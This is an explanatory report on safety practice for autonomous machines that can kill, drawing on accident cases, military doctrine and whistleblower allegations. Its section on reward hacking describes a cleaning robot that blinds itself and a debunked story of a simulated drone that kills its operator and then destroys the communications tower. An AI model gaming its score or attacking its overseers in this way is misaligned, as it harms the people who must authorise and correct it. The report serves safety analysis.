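# Safety practice for autonomous machines that can kill, and what operators without a laboratory's resources lack

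## The machines, and what a regular laboratory has in place

An autonomous machine senses its surroundings, chooses what to do and acts for some period without a person approving each action. Armed drones, driverless cars, factory robots and walking robots can all work this way, and most of them can kill because they hold a lot of energy and release it near people. Safety practice for such machines means listing what could go wrong, keeping people out of the way, limiting what the software may command, testing the machine, handling it day to day, and finding the cause when somebody dies. Large organisations such as defence programmes, manufacturers and universities with safety departments developed most of this practice. Combat units, start-ups, front-line workshops and hobbyists now run similar machines with few of those organisations' resources.

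### Energy that can kill

A machine does not need intelligence to kill someone. *Robots Are Already Killing People* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2023) describes how Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant, died in 1979. Staff thought a one-ton robot was running too slowly, so Williams climbed into a storage rack to help move things along. The robot kept moving and struck his head. Two years later, a robot at Kawasaki Heavy Industries killed Kenji Urada, who had gone to inspect a fault and stood in its path. An arm following its programme with a man in the way would explain his death just as well as the account in a book that Schneier and Ottenheimer quote, in which the robot worked out that the efficient way to remove a threat was to push him into the next machine. That account is hard to believe of a 1981 factory arm. The simpler explanation also points to a problem engineers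 can fix, which is that Urada could reach the arm while it had power. Workplace robots caused 41 recorded deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017, which Schneier and Ottenheimer think is probably an undercount.

Moving mass killed both men. The energy of a moving body is half its mass times the square of its speed, so a two-tonne car at 50 kilometres an hour carries about 190 kilojoules. Height also stores energy. An unarmed 20-kilogram drone at 100 metres has roughly 20 kilojoules, and switching off its motors releases that energy as it falls. A rotor or saw blade can kill with far less energy because it concentrates the energy on a thin edge.

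Projectiles and explosives can harm people at a distance from the machine. In South Africa in 2007, a robotic anti-aircraft gun swung out of control, possibly because of a software failure, and killed nine soldiers. Schneier and Ottenheimer report that it fired dozens of rounds in less than a second, too fast for any bystander to press a stop button. Explosives also keep their energy after the machine has crashed and its battery has died.

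### Who decides, and when

How much a person decides varies from machine to machine, and four arrangements cover most of the range.

Under remote control, a person steers the machine throughout. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, defines a remotely operated platform as one that an operator elsewhere actively controls. The Switchblade 600 comes close to this. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it has a target and then dives into it. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, human pilots flew earlier versions for most of the mission and gave up control only at the final dive. The same drone could keep pursuing a selected target after losing its data link, so it could act autonomously for the last few seconds.

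With human approval, which engineers call having a human "in the loop", a person approves or rejects what the machine proposes. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack.

Under human supervision, the machine acts unless somebody stops it, and the human is "on the loop". With Tesla's Autopilot, the familiar civilian case, the car steers and brakes while the driver watches and has to take over when the car makes a mistake. Schneier and Ottenheimer note that by 2023 official estimates implicated Autopilot in more than 40 deaths.

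In a fully autonomous machine, nobody is in either position. A driverless taxi works this way within its service area. Just Security cites the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025. It can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator. Israel's Harpy, which homes in on enemy radars, arguably had this ability in the early 1990s.

A machine's authority to act should be considered separately from the complexity of its logic. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) plots the two on separate axes. One axis runs from automatic functions, which always give the same output for the same input, to functions that a machine has learned. The other is how far the machine may act on its own decisions. A radar-homing drone like the Harpy can have full authority and fairly simple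 logic, while an elaborate image classifier that only recommends targets has no authority. Proving a machine safe gets harder along both axes.

Official categories fit the four arrangements only loosely. The directive counts a supervised weapon as a kind of autonomous weapon, because it too can pick and attack targets without further input. Its "semi-autonomous" class includes weapons whose operator has chosen a specific group of targets beforehand, so one approval may cover many actions. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and by the time the swarm arrives the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the approval still covers a lone tank under some trees. A sensible partial answer, from the Department of Defense's 2021 guide, is to put an expiry time on every such authorisation.

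A machine's level of autonomy also depends partly on policy. Anduril has marketed the Altius with an "operator on the loop", but its chief executive says users keep a human in the loop. The hardware would allow either. This complicates safety work because a commander can change the setting in an afternoon, and evidence gathered for one level does not carry over to the next. The pressure is towards less human approval. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, describes a revised US targeting doctrine that foresees a move from humans starting actions to AI starting them while humans monitor. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The White House has meanwhile ordered a review of the directive itself.

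### Hazard, mishap, risk and safe state

Safety engineers use a few ordinary words in narrow senses, usually taken from the US military's system-safety standard. Rodriguez (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, presented the standard's definitions to a conference of engineers. According to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, these definitions are a mandatory minimum for any US defence system.

A hazard is a condition that could lead to death, injury or damage, and a mishap is an unplanned event that causes any of these. A cracked rotor is a hazard, and if it comes off and cuts a bystander, that is a mishap. A missile strike on the target its crew chose is not a mishap, even if it kills many people, because the crew intended it. If the missile accidentally lands among the crew's own infantry, that is a mishap. Risk combines how severe a mishap would be with how likely it is. A crew can reduce the severity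 by flying a lighter drone, or the likelihood by checking the rotors more often.

In the body of the Department of Defense guide, a safe state is one in which the machine poses an acceptable risk for its mode and location. The guide's example is the state "weapons armed". This state is unsafe during transport and preparation, because people are standing around the weapon and nobody needs it armed. During an attack it is safe, except to the enemy. The hardware is the same in both cases, but the phase of the work is different, and so are the people nearby and the machine's purpose.

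The same guide's glossary defines a safe state more strictly, as one in which the machine can do no harm to anyone or anything. This conflicts with the looser definition, which is more useful because few dangerous machines have a harmless state while they are working. A hovering drone that cuts its motors falls on whoever is below. A driverless car can safely stop dead in a car park, but doing so in the fast lane is dangerous. Someone therefore has to work out the safe state for each phase separately, and someone with authority has to decide what risk is acceptable in it. The guide advises treating the machine as unsafe until the crew has verified that it is in a safe state, which is much more demanding than assuming it is safe because no alarm has gone off.

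### What a well-run laboratory has

Much of a laboratory's protection is physical, and the University of Illinois's robot rules are a fair example. In the Grainger College of Engineering's *Robotics Safety*, last updated in May 2026, the preferred safeguard is a barrier with an interlock, a device that prevents a dangerous action unless a stated condition holds. If someone opens the gate, the robot stops. Fixed guards must require tools to remove. Chains and painted lines are acceptable only where the risk is low, and alarms and lights may supplement a barrier but never replace it. The emergency stop must override every other function. The arm must also not drop or throw its load when it loses power, a problem similar to that of a hovering drone, which falls if its power is cut.

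The other safeguards are written procedures, records and trained staff. Illinois researchers must assess the risk of each task on each robot and use the result to write a procedure of no more than nine steps. Before servicing a machine, they cut its power and lock the switch in the off position so that nobody can restart it while a colleague is inside. The Grainger College of Engineering also asks for a maintenance schedule that covers the emergency stops and sensors, a list of authorised users, and refresher training with records. Anyone who has to stand near a live robot to programme it must be trained and must run it slowly.

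The principal investigator, the academic who leads the project, is responsible for most of this. Because the investigator also wants the project's results, the laboratory needs a safety office outside the project, with staff who can stop the experiment and whose careers do not depend on it.

US law requires some of that structure for chemistry. The laboratory standard, 29 CFR 1910.1450, dates from 1990 and covers hazardous chemicals in laboratories. It requires the employer to write a chemical hygiene plan, put a named officer in charge of it, train the staff, and review the plan every year. The plan must also state which operations need approval before anyone starts them. This may be the most valuable requirement, because a researcher has to describe a dangerous experiment to someone else before starting it. The standard does not cover robots, but nothing in its design is specific to chemicals.

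A good laboratory also collects and shares reports of incidents, including those that hurt nobody. It answers to insurers and government inspectors as well. An insurer can ask how the laboratory controls a danger before agreeing to cover it, and can raise the premium or refuse. An inspector can examine the laboratory and impose a penalty. Such scrutiny has usually followed a disaster. Schneier and Ottenheimer trace American rules on steam boilers to the Grover Shoe Factory disaster of 1905. Before then, companies had argued that big steam machines were too complex for hasty regulation.

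### When laboratories fail

These safeguards protect people only if the laboratory uses them. In December 2008 Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles, was drawing up a liquid that ignites in air when the syringe came apart. She was not wearing a laboratory coat. Her clothes caught fire, and she died 18 days later. California's workplace-safety agency found no record that anyone had trained her for the work. It also found that the university had not corrected problems that its own safety inspectors had noted about two months earlier, including missing coats.

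In January 2010, two graduate students at Texas Tech University made roughly 10 grams of an explosive compound, although their research group's limit was 0.1 grams. The compound exploded, and one of them lost three fingers and injured an eye. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal body that investigates chemical accidents but cannot issue fines, reported in 2011 that the limit was communicated by word of mouth and that nobody had formally assessed the danger of explosion. The university had drawn no general lesson from earlier near misses. The board also criticised the laboratory standard, which was written with poisoning in mind and gave little guidance on explosion hazards.

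Michele Dufault, a Yale undergraduate, died in April 2011 when a lathe caught her hair late at night in a university workshop. Federal inspectors concluded that the lathe lacked proper guards. Yale disputed their findings. The inspectors' agency issued no penalty because its powers cover employees and Dufault was a student.

All three universities had safety staff and rules, but people didn't carry out the rules at the bench, where someone has to correct the fault, ask about the quantity or fit the guard. It is therefore fairest to compare a small workshop with a laboratory whose safety resources work in practice. A start-up whose two engineers check each other's tests may be better off than a department with safety rules nobody reads, though the start-up will still have no one outside it to notice if the engineers stop checking.

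| Resource | Accident it prevents |
|---|---|
| Safety office outside the project | A leader with a deadline runs a test that someone with nothing to gain from it would have stopped |
| Written procedures | A technician forgets a step and reaches into a machine that still has power |
| Approval of dangerous experiments | A student makes a hundred times the agreed quantity and nobody hears of it beforehand |
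| Training records | A newcomer handles something lethal because everyone assumes that somebody else taught them |
| Guarded rooms | A person walks within reach of a moving arm or a spinning rotor |
| Maintenance | A worn brake lets a load fall, or the emergency stop fails the first time anyone needs it |
| Incident reports | A second team repeats, with injuries, the near miss that the first team kept to itself |
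| Insurer | A firm keeps running a machine whose danger costs it nothing until someone dies |
| Inspector | A fault that everyone knows about stays in place until it kills someone |

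## How machines that act on their own cause accidents

Autonomous machines cause accidents in several ways, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about another. A part can break, a sensor can mistake one thing for another, or software can follow its instructions exactly in a situation its programmers never thought of. A machine can also reach its goal in a way that hurts someone, set off a second machine, or lose the radio link a person would have used to stop it. Many accidents combine two or three of these causes, and the popular explanation for an accident is sometimes wrong.

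### A broken part

An official inquiry blamed a mechanical part for the October 2007 accident in which an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers. Writers often cite the gun as a robot that went wrong, and Schneier and Ottenheimer mention a possible software failure.

Lekota (2007), in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, described the accident to parliament as minister of defence. On 12 October, the exercise's first day with live ammunition, eight twin-barrelled 35-millimetre guns stood in a line at the army's training centre at Lohatla in the Northern Cape, 20 metres apart and facing the same way. The crews had set the guns to manual, which meant aiming each one at a ground target and then clamping the barrel in position. The gun at the right-hand end stopped firing, and technicians repaired it while the others carried on, as was normal drill. When its crew resumed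 firing, the gun swung all the way to the left, towards its neighbours, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second. Nine people died and 15 were injured.

The software theory came from early press coverage. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) asked whether a glitch was to blame, and the headline of a MountainRunner blog post, *Robot kills 9, injuries 14*, had already called the gun a robot. The army's spokesman had said at the outset that the army assumed a mechanical problem, but he also called the gun "computerised", and the press gave that more emphasis.

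A board of inquiry led by a retired general gave its findings in January 2008. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports the board's finding that a connection had broken between the lever that selects hand or motor drive and the gearbox that turns the gun. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa about that failure or explained how to maintain or correct the part. The board recommended a redesign and new tests before the army accepted the guns again.

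The police reached the same conclusion. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reported that both investigations found a mechanical error, with no software glitch and no human negligence. The finding about software is fairly convincing, since the crew had the gun in manual mode and the sheared pins could be counted. The finding about negligence is weaker, because Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, told Engelbrecht that the gun's end-stops seemed to have been missing. End-stops keep a gun from turning outside its permitted arc and cut power to the mounting if it starts to. With them in place, the same breakage might have hurt nobody. Outsiders could not check how the board dealt with this, because the army did not release the full report. Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT* shows that an opposition party was still asking for it under a later minister.

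### Obedient software and mistaken sensors

Ordinary programming errors are common. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. Even at the lower rate, the 20 million lines in an F-35 fighter would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most never matter, and some appear only in unusual conditions. According to a retired general, all the onboard computers on eight F-22 fighters failed when the aircraft crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The crossing was predictable, but testing had not shown what the software would do there.

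Even software free of errors of this kind can cause harm while doing what its programmers specified. Suppose a commander allows a machine to attack any unidentified vehicle that moves in a stretch of desert where only the enemy drives. If an ambulance or a bus full of civilians then arrives, the machine applies its rule and attacks, although nothing in it has malfunctioned. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, uses a similar case to illustrate distributional shift, a change from the conditions in which a system learned. More testing where only the enemy drives would not reveal the problem, because the rule works there.

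When a sensor misclassifies what it detects, the software starts from false information. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles after its satellites picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction because he thought nobody would begin a nuclear war with just five missiles. He was drawing on knowledge that was not in the satellite data.

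The mistakes of a trained image classifier can be harder to predict. Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune showed in 2015 that a neural network could label what looked to people like static or wavy lines as an animal, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. They searched for such images deliberately, so their result gives no error rate for ordinary use, but it does show that a high confidence score is poor protection against mistakes. In an old and possibly invented story, a network that seemed to recognise tanks had actually learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. UNIDIR treats the story as a case of a machine gaming its score, but it works better as a warning about testing, because the network would also have done well on more photographs from the same days.

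### A goal met in a harmful way

Some machines learn by trial and error, with a score for each result. They may find a way to raise the score that their designers would have forbidden if they had thought of it, which engineers call reward hacking. UNIDIR borrows a harmless example from Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, in which a cleaning robot is rewarded when there is no mess, and disables its own vision so that it cannot find any.

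The best-known military example is a simulated test that never took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, as PolitiFact recounts. In his account, a drone had to find and destroy missile sites while a human gave the final instruction. The drone earned points for destroying sites, so it killed the operator when refused permission. Its trainers then taught it that killing the operator lost points, and it destroyed the communications tower instead.

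On 2 June the Air Force denied running any such simulation. Demarest (2023), in *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*, reported that its spokesperson called the story "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation". Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and that the idea came from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes him as saying, "We've never run that experiment."

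Some outlets, such as The War Zone, added the correction to their articles, but others did not. In October 2026 the site of the Belarusian broadcaster CTV.by still presented the story as a real test, on an undated page that relays a British newspaper report from June 2023. TV Azteca's *Dron operado por Inteligencia Artificial mata a su operador humano* also presents it as real. Both pages contain old, uncorrected errors and no new evidence.

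The story is odd even as a thought experiment, because a drone that needs approval before each attack gains nothing by killing the only person who can give it. The story works only if the drone may attack unless someone objects, its scoring system doesn't penalize killing people on its own side, and the simulator lets it shoot at them. An engineer could remove most of the incentive by treating silence as a refusal.

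### Other machines, and lost links

Two machines can each behave as designed and cause an accident together. UNIDIR points to "flash crashes" in financial markets, where trading programs reacted to one another at speeds that made the damage worse. Something similar could happen between two patrol drones on opposite sides of a border if both are programmed to treat a radar lock as an attack and shoot back. If one locked on to the other during a routine check, the other would open fire. Neither army could have found this problem in testing, because neither has the other's software.

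Interference can also make a machine act on false information. Stray radio signals can make it detect a target that does not exist, as probably happened before a US Patriot battery shot down an American fighter in 2003. An intruder can do worse by taking control of the machine. In 2015 two hackers revealed they could take over the steering, brakes and transmission of certain cars on the road.

When a radio link fails, the machine may go on working while the people responsible for it can no longer see what it is doing or stop it. Some machines have no radio link at all. A Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. ČT24's *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty*, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts found no radio in the wreckage. According to Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going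 back*, operators had programmed the drone to fly to a petrol station, where its software chose the exact object to hit, most likely some propane tanks. It missed and exploded nearby. The attack was deliberate, not an accident, but nobody could have called the drone back if it had been a mistake.

### How much damage before somebody stops it

Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, assumes that autonomous weapons work properly most of the time and accepts that they may fail less often than people. He worries about how much damage a faulty machine can do before somebody corrects it. That depends on its task and surroundings, how fast it acts, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long people take to notice and intervene. Because identical machines run the same software, a flaw in one is probably in all of them, so Scharre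 counts the damage across the whole fleet.

He gives no equation, but a simple one captures most of the argument:

damage = harm rate × delay before the stop × number of machines sharing the flaw

The numbers in this example are invented. An army has 50 drones with the same software, which mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles in low evening sun. Each drone attacks a tractor every ten minutes, which is a harm rate of 0.1 attacks a minute. If a person has to approve each attack, and the crews ground every drone within a minute of the first mistake, there are 0.1 × 1 × 50, or five, wrong attacks. If people only supervise, and need five minutes to understand what they are seeing, there are 25. If the drones have no radio link and fly for 40 minutes, there are 200. The number of munitions also limits the total, because a drone that carries four can make only four wrong attacks however long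 it flies.

The equation leaves out how often the flaw appears, and averages can mislead. Suppose people fly the 50 drones instead, and each person has a one per cent chance of making one wrong attack on each outing of the whole force. Together they average half a wrong attack per outing. If the software flaw appears on one outing in a thousand and causes 200 wrong attacks, the software averages 0.2 per outing, so it looks safer. But 50 people who make mistakes independently will almost never make even ten wrong attacks on the same outing, while the software will eventually make 200. Scharre's argument is about these rare, large accidents. It is weaker where people's mistakes are not independent, for example because they had the same training and trust the same screen.

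Scharre shows the effect of delay and magazine size by comparing weapons that could all use the same radar-seeking sensor, which might be wrong equally often in each. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it has far more chances to find the wrong radar, but it destroys itself in its first attack. A reusable drone with several missiles could keep attacking until it ran out of them.

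The delay can be long even when somebody is watching the machine. Scharre describes the steering wheel of a driverless car in fast, dense traffic as an illusion of control if the person behind it is not paying attention. The delay lasts until somebody makes the right correction, which can take much longer than noticing the problem. On Air France Flight 447 in June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots identified the loss of speed readings within 11 seconds, while the aircraft was still flying normally. They then misunderstood the aircraft's behaviour so badly that it stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

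The equation's last term also applies to mechanical flaws. After the Lohatla accident, the South African army stopped firing all its 35-millimetre anti-aircraft guns until it knew the cause, according to a parliamentary reply on the People's Assembly site. This was wise, because ten of the 48 guns had sheared pins. An operator with no engineers to spare can take a similar precaution by running a software update on one machine for a week before installing it on the rest.

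### Whether accidents are normal

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning their parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and the operators cannot see. They are also tightly coupled, with no slack between one event and the next, so a small failure spreads before anyone can step in.

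Scharre retells Perrow's main example, the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened and stuck open, and its indicator failed. The control room had some 2,000 alarms, and its operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost a billion dollars. Any one of these faults would have been easy to deal with, but nobody had foreseen the combination.

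Part of Perrow's claim is only arithmetic. If a machine has a probability p of failing on each run, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in 10,000, the chance over 10,000 runs is about 63 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to simple equipment such as ladders. His more interesting claim is that nobody can work out p beforehand for a complex system, because nobody has foreseen the combination of failures that turns out to be fatal.

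Scharre applies the idea of a normal accident too widely. His examples include the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, where waves more than 40 feet high came over 30-foot walls and knocked out 12 of the 13 backup generators. A wall that is too low is a much simpler problem than the one at Three Mile Island. The Lohatla accident was simpler still, since a similar pin had already failed elsewhere and the crews stood where a swinging barrel could hit them. Calling such an accident normal would excuse people who could have prevented it.

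Other researchers studied organisations that seemed to prove Perrow wrong, such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear plants that had fewer accidents than expected. High-reliability theory, which grew out of this work, holds that good organisation can make even very dangerous technology extremely safe. According to the theory, leaders must put safety first and let people on the spot make decisions, crews must train constantly and learn from their errors, and duplicate equipment must cover for parts that fail.

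The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). This was a favorable case for high-reliability theory, because the forces in charge had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and no accidental nuclear explosion had ever occurred. But Sagan found a long series of close calls and concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. The evidence did not settle the question, because high-reliability theory would also predict the absence of accidental explosions.

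UNIDIR reprints Sagan's comparison of the theories. Applied to autonomous machines, it leads to different expectations:

| Situation | High-reliability theory | Normal accidents theory |
|---|---|---|
| Two units run the same drone, one of them far more carefully | The careful unit has very few accidents | Both units have a serious accident eventually, because the drone's design makes some unavoidable |
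| A team adds a second sensor and a backup controller | The backup takes over when the first part fails | The extra parts interact in unexpected ways, and the crew takes more risks because it trusts the backup |
| A crew practises failures in a simulator | Practice prepares it for surprises | It cannot practise a failure that nobody has imagined |
| A machine nearly hits someone | The team reports the incident and corrects the cause | Somebody denies responsibility or files a poor report, and the lesson is lost |

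The UNIDIR paper leans towards Perrow. It names no author, but John Borrie, a researcher at the institute, took part in the expert meeting behind it, and it cites his 2014 talk on catastrophic accidents in complex systems. The paper points out that high-reliability methods depend on people who can see what is happening and step in, while an autonomous machine is supposed to manage without them. High-reliability theory could therefore be right about aircraft carriers and still be of little help with a drone that is out of contact. Military aims make this worse. A commander may order radio silence to surprise the enemy, even though it prevents the operator from seeing a fault, and may also want the machine to be hard to predict.

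UNIDIR also doubts that a human partner solves the problem. People tend to trust a machine that is usually right, and they lose track of what it is doing once it works by itself. UNIDIR warns that an operator in this position may be little more than a scapegoat. Scharre wants human-machine teams wherever possible, but he disagrees with UNIDIR less than this suggests, because he accepts that an operator may notice a failure only after it has begun. He values the operator for limiting the damage, which is possible when the machine is slow enough and the operator understands it well enough to act in time. Neither had a record of accidents with autonomous weapons to draw on in 2016, so both argued largely from reactors, aircraft and older military systems.

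For a small team, the two theories differ most in the resources they take to apply. The high-reliability approach requires trained people, constant practice and time to study every near miss. Perrow thought that society should live with some dangerous systems, shut others down and radically redesign the rest. Redesigning a small machine can take few resources. The team can remove unneeded functions, lower the machine's speed, and add a few seconds between its decision and its action so that somebody can cancel the action.

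## Why many operators lack a laboratory's safety resources

Combat units, start-ups and front-line workshops lack safety staff, test ranges and outside reviewers for different reasons. Some are under orders to hurry. Others are too small to pay for these resources, work within range of enemy artillery, or face weaker legal requirements than a factory does. A few have plenty of money and skilled engineers, but nobody who feels able to object. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another; a grant, for example, won't help much if the main problem is artillery.

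### Orders to hurry

The US military's official policy has been to field drones quickly since 10 July 2025, when Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025). "Our major risk is risk-avoidance," he wrote in the covering letter. He wanted every squad to have cheap, expendable drones by the end of 2026. His orders deal mainly with drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kilograms), which the military classes as Groups 1 and 2. He considered these more like munitions than aircraft, so he wanted the services to treat them as consumables and replace them often.

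Several of the orders removed or shortened safety checks. With few exceptions, small drones no longer need an airworthiness approval or a material release, which is the military's confirmation that equipment is safe and ready to issue. Hegseth also told the Joint Chiefs to remove small drones from the common minimum standard for training operators, and left training to each service. Boards that review requests to arm a small drone must respond within 30 days, and a battery certification should take no more than a week. A colonel or naval captain may buy, test and train with small drones, including laboratory prototypes and drones that troops have made. If troops build a drone with components from the Pentagon's approved list, the finished drone does not need to be on the list, although it can still be dangerous if it is badly assembled.

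The 30-day limit requires a board to respond, but the board can still refuse. The limit's effect depends on how many requests arrive and how many people read them. If requests increase tenfold and the staff stays the same, each request gets a tenth of the attention. The Department of Defense memorandum contains no commitment to add staff to the boards.

Software changes could be a bigger problem. Hegseth wanted updates to reach drones within hours, after an automated cybersecurity check and a commander's quick approval, and he wanted the models retrained each night on that day's data. A cybersecurity check looks for ways an intruder could get in, so it would not show whether the retrained model can tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle as well as the previous day's model could.

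Hegseth let colonels test autonomous small drones on their own authority only if the drones were non-lethal and the surroundings controlled. He ordered the services to set up at least three national ranges for drone training, and to budget centrally for tests so that units would not have to use up their operating funds. But he wanted the department to rate its contracting officers and programme executives by speed of delivery, flexibility and responsiveness, and did not include safety among the criteria.

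Six weeks earlier he had cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office from 94 people to 46, arguing that some of its work was redundant. Congress created the office in 1983 so that people outside the weapons programmes would judge whether new weapons work under realistic conditions. It mostly oversees large programmes, so a squad with a cheap drone would seldom have dealt with it directly. The cut may still hurt the squad, because the office also writes guidance on testing and publishes a yearly report on how weapons performed.

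The Pentagon has since moved some control back to the centre. In the renamed Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), dated 29 June, Hegseth created a single manager for most drones and other unmanned machines. The manager will set safety certification standards, oversee operational testing and decide when a machine is ready for mass production, and can halt the fielding of any system as far as the law allows. This could help small units a good deal, since they would have a standard to follow instead of inventing one. But the same manager also directs budgets and has to get drones to the troops quickly, and Hegseth told other officials that "speed of execution is paramount." A principal investigator in a university laboratory has the same conflict of interest on a much smaller scale.

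Within 30 days of appointment, the manager must start hiring for a list of functions that includes planning, law, communications and travel. Safety and testing are not on the list, though nothing prevents the manager from hiring for them. The 2026 memorandum builds on the 2025 one and does not repeal its exemptions. It also does not restore the test office's staff or mention the office. The largest acquisition programmes, where the office does most of its work, remain outside the manager's portfolio.

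### Money, and a company that had plenty

A safety engineer's salary is about the same in a small firm as in a large one, so hiring one adds roughly a fifth to the payroll of a firm of five people but only 0.2 per cent to that of a firm of 500. Safety spending can seem even harder to justify when the machines are cheap. If a drone costs $500 and a proper review costs $5,000, a commander can buy ten drones for the price of the review, and may prefer to fly them and see what happens. This can be reasonable if only the drones get damaged.

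Lack of money cannot explain the safety problems at Shield AI, an American defence company that investors valued at $12.7 billion in March 2026. The company makes the V-BAT, a drone that takes off and lands vertically and costs about $1 million. *Drone crashes and severed fingers* (Jeans, 2026), a Reuters investigation of the company's safety record, drew on interviews with 21 former employees, industry executives and investors, and on a whistleblower's complaint, a lawsuit and company presentations.

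The V-BAT has seriously injured two people's hands. In the first case, it partly severed a US Navy official's fingers during a test. Shield AI responded with new landing gear and warning stickers near the propeller, and its chief executive at the time called the result "a radically better airplane". On 12 May 2026, during a training exercise on a boat off the Texas coast, a V-BAT propeller severed two of a Romanian navy official's fingers and fractured a third. Surgeons operated twice to reattach the severed fingers. Her condition then worsened, and she was still in a military hospital on 25 May.

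Shield AI blamed the second injury on a violation of safety procedures and denied that the product was defective, but did not say which procedure was violated. Romania's defence ministry was still investigating and thought it too early to assign fault. Even if the company is right, a second injury of the same kind suggests that stickers and procedures were not enough. The University of Illinois would ask for a barrier, though one is harder to fit on a small boat than in a laboratory.

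Crashes during testing or training destroyed more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in Shield AI's own fleet within 18 months, two people with knowledge of the matter told Reuters. One V-BAT crash-landed on a runway in Portugal in September 2025, during a NATO-led event. In February 2026 the company announced that it was pausing flights for several weeks to find the causes of a series of crashes, one of which had started a grass fire in Texas that burned more than 40 acres.

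Shield AI did not comment on the losses in its own fleet. It said that it had a strong safety record, that mishaps are common with this kind of drone, and that its customers had had only ten since early 2025, a count that does not include the test fleet. It also said that the V-BAT had flown 18,000 hours since 2019. Those hours are less reassuring than they look. If they cover every V-BAT, the test fleet lost more than one aircraft per 360 hours flown during those 18 months, because it flew only part of the total in that time.

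In the most alarming incident, which hurt nobody, two employees flew a Cessna near a V-BAT in July 2025 to test whether the drone could detect and avoid other aircraft. The drone did not detect them, and they had to steer out of its way. One of them had brought his young son along, according to two people with knowledge of the incident. A test of an unproven sensor should include inexpensive precautions in case the sensor fails, such as keeping the two aircraft at different heights and carrying only the people needed for the test.

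### People who object

Jacob Miller, a former product manager at Shield AI, alleges that the company fired him after he raised concerns about air safety. In a complaint filed with the US Department of Labor in May 2026, he also alleges that Shield AI told the Greek military a V-BAT drone was flying autonomously when a person was piloting it. He accuses the company of falsifying or removing data in its mishap reports and using the revised data to win contracts with the US Navy's aviation command and several foreign customers. Ukraine, one of the customers he names, declined to comment, and the others did not respond. Miller has also sued. *Shield AI Worker Alleges Data Fraud, 'Sexual Violence' By Exec* (Brewer, 2026) describes what appears to be his suit, filed in a Texas federal court on 28 May. That suit also contains allegations unrelated to aircraft.

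Shield AI believes that the claims lack merit and intends to defend itself vigorously. No court had ruled on them when Reuters published its investigation in June. The article opens by stating that the company dismissed several people who had raised safety concerns, but its evidence about other employees is thinner. According to people with knowledge of the matter, at least three such people "were fired, or have left the company", which could include someone who resigned for a better job. The company hired a law firm in 2025 to look into complaints about safety and a hostile workplace, but Reuters could not find out what the firm concluded.

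Another lawsuit concerns Wisk Aero, Boeing's autonomous air taxi subsidiary. *Boeing's autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit* (Popa, 2026) reports a former manager's allegation that Wisk, to meet a deadline, cut software testing that the Federal Aviation Administration requires, then fired the manager for reporting it internally. *Former Wisk Manager Sues Over Alleged eVTOL Software Testing Issues* (Walsh, 2026) covered the same suit for the aviation press. These too are allegations, but if they are true, a wealthy parent company and a federal regulator were not enough to protect someone who objected.

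Outsiders find it hard to judge whether a company dismissed someone for complaining. The dismissal may have an unrelated cause, and a company that does punish complaints will usually have another reason on file. But if other employees believe that the last person who objected lost his job for it, they will keep quiet whether or not they are right. A start-up is especially vulnerable to this, because the person who hears the objection is often the one who promised the delivery date.

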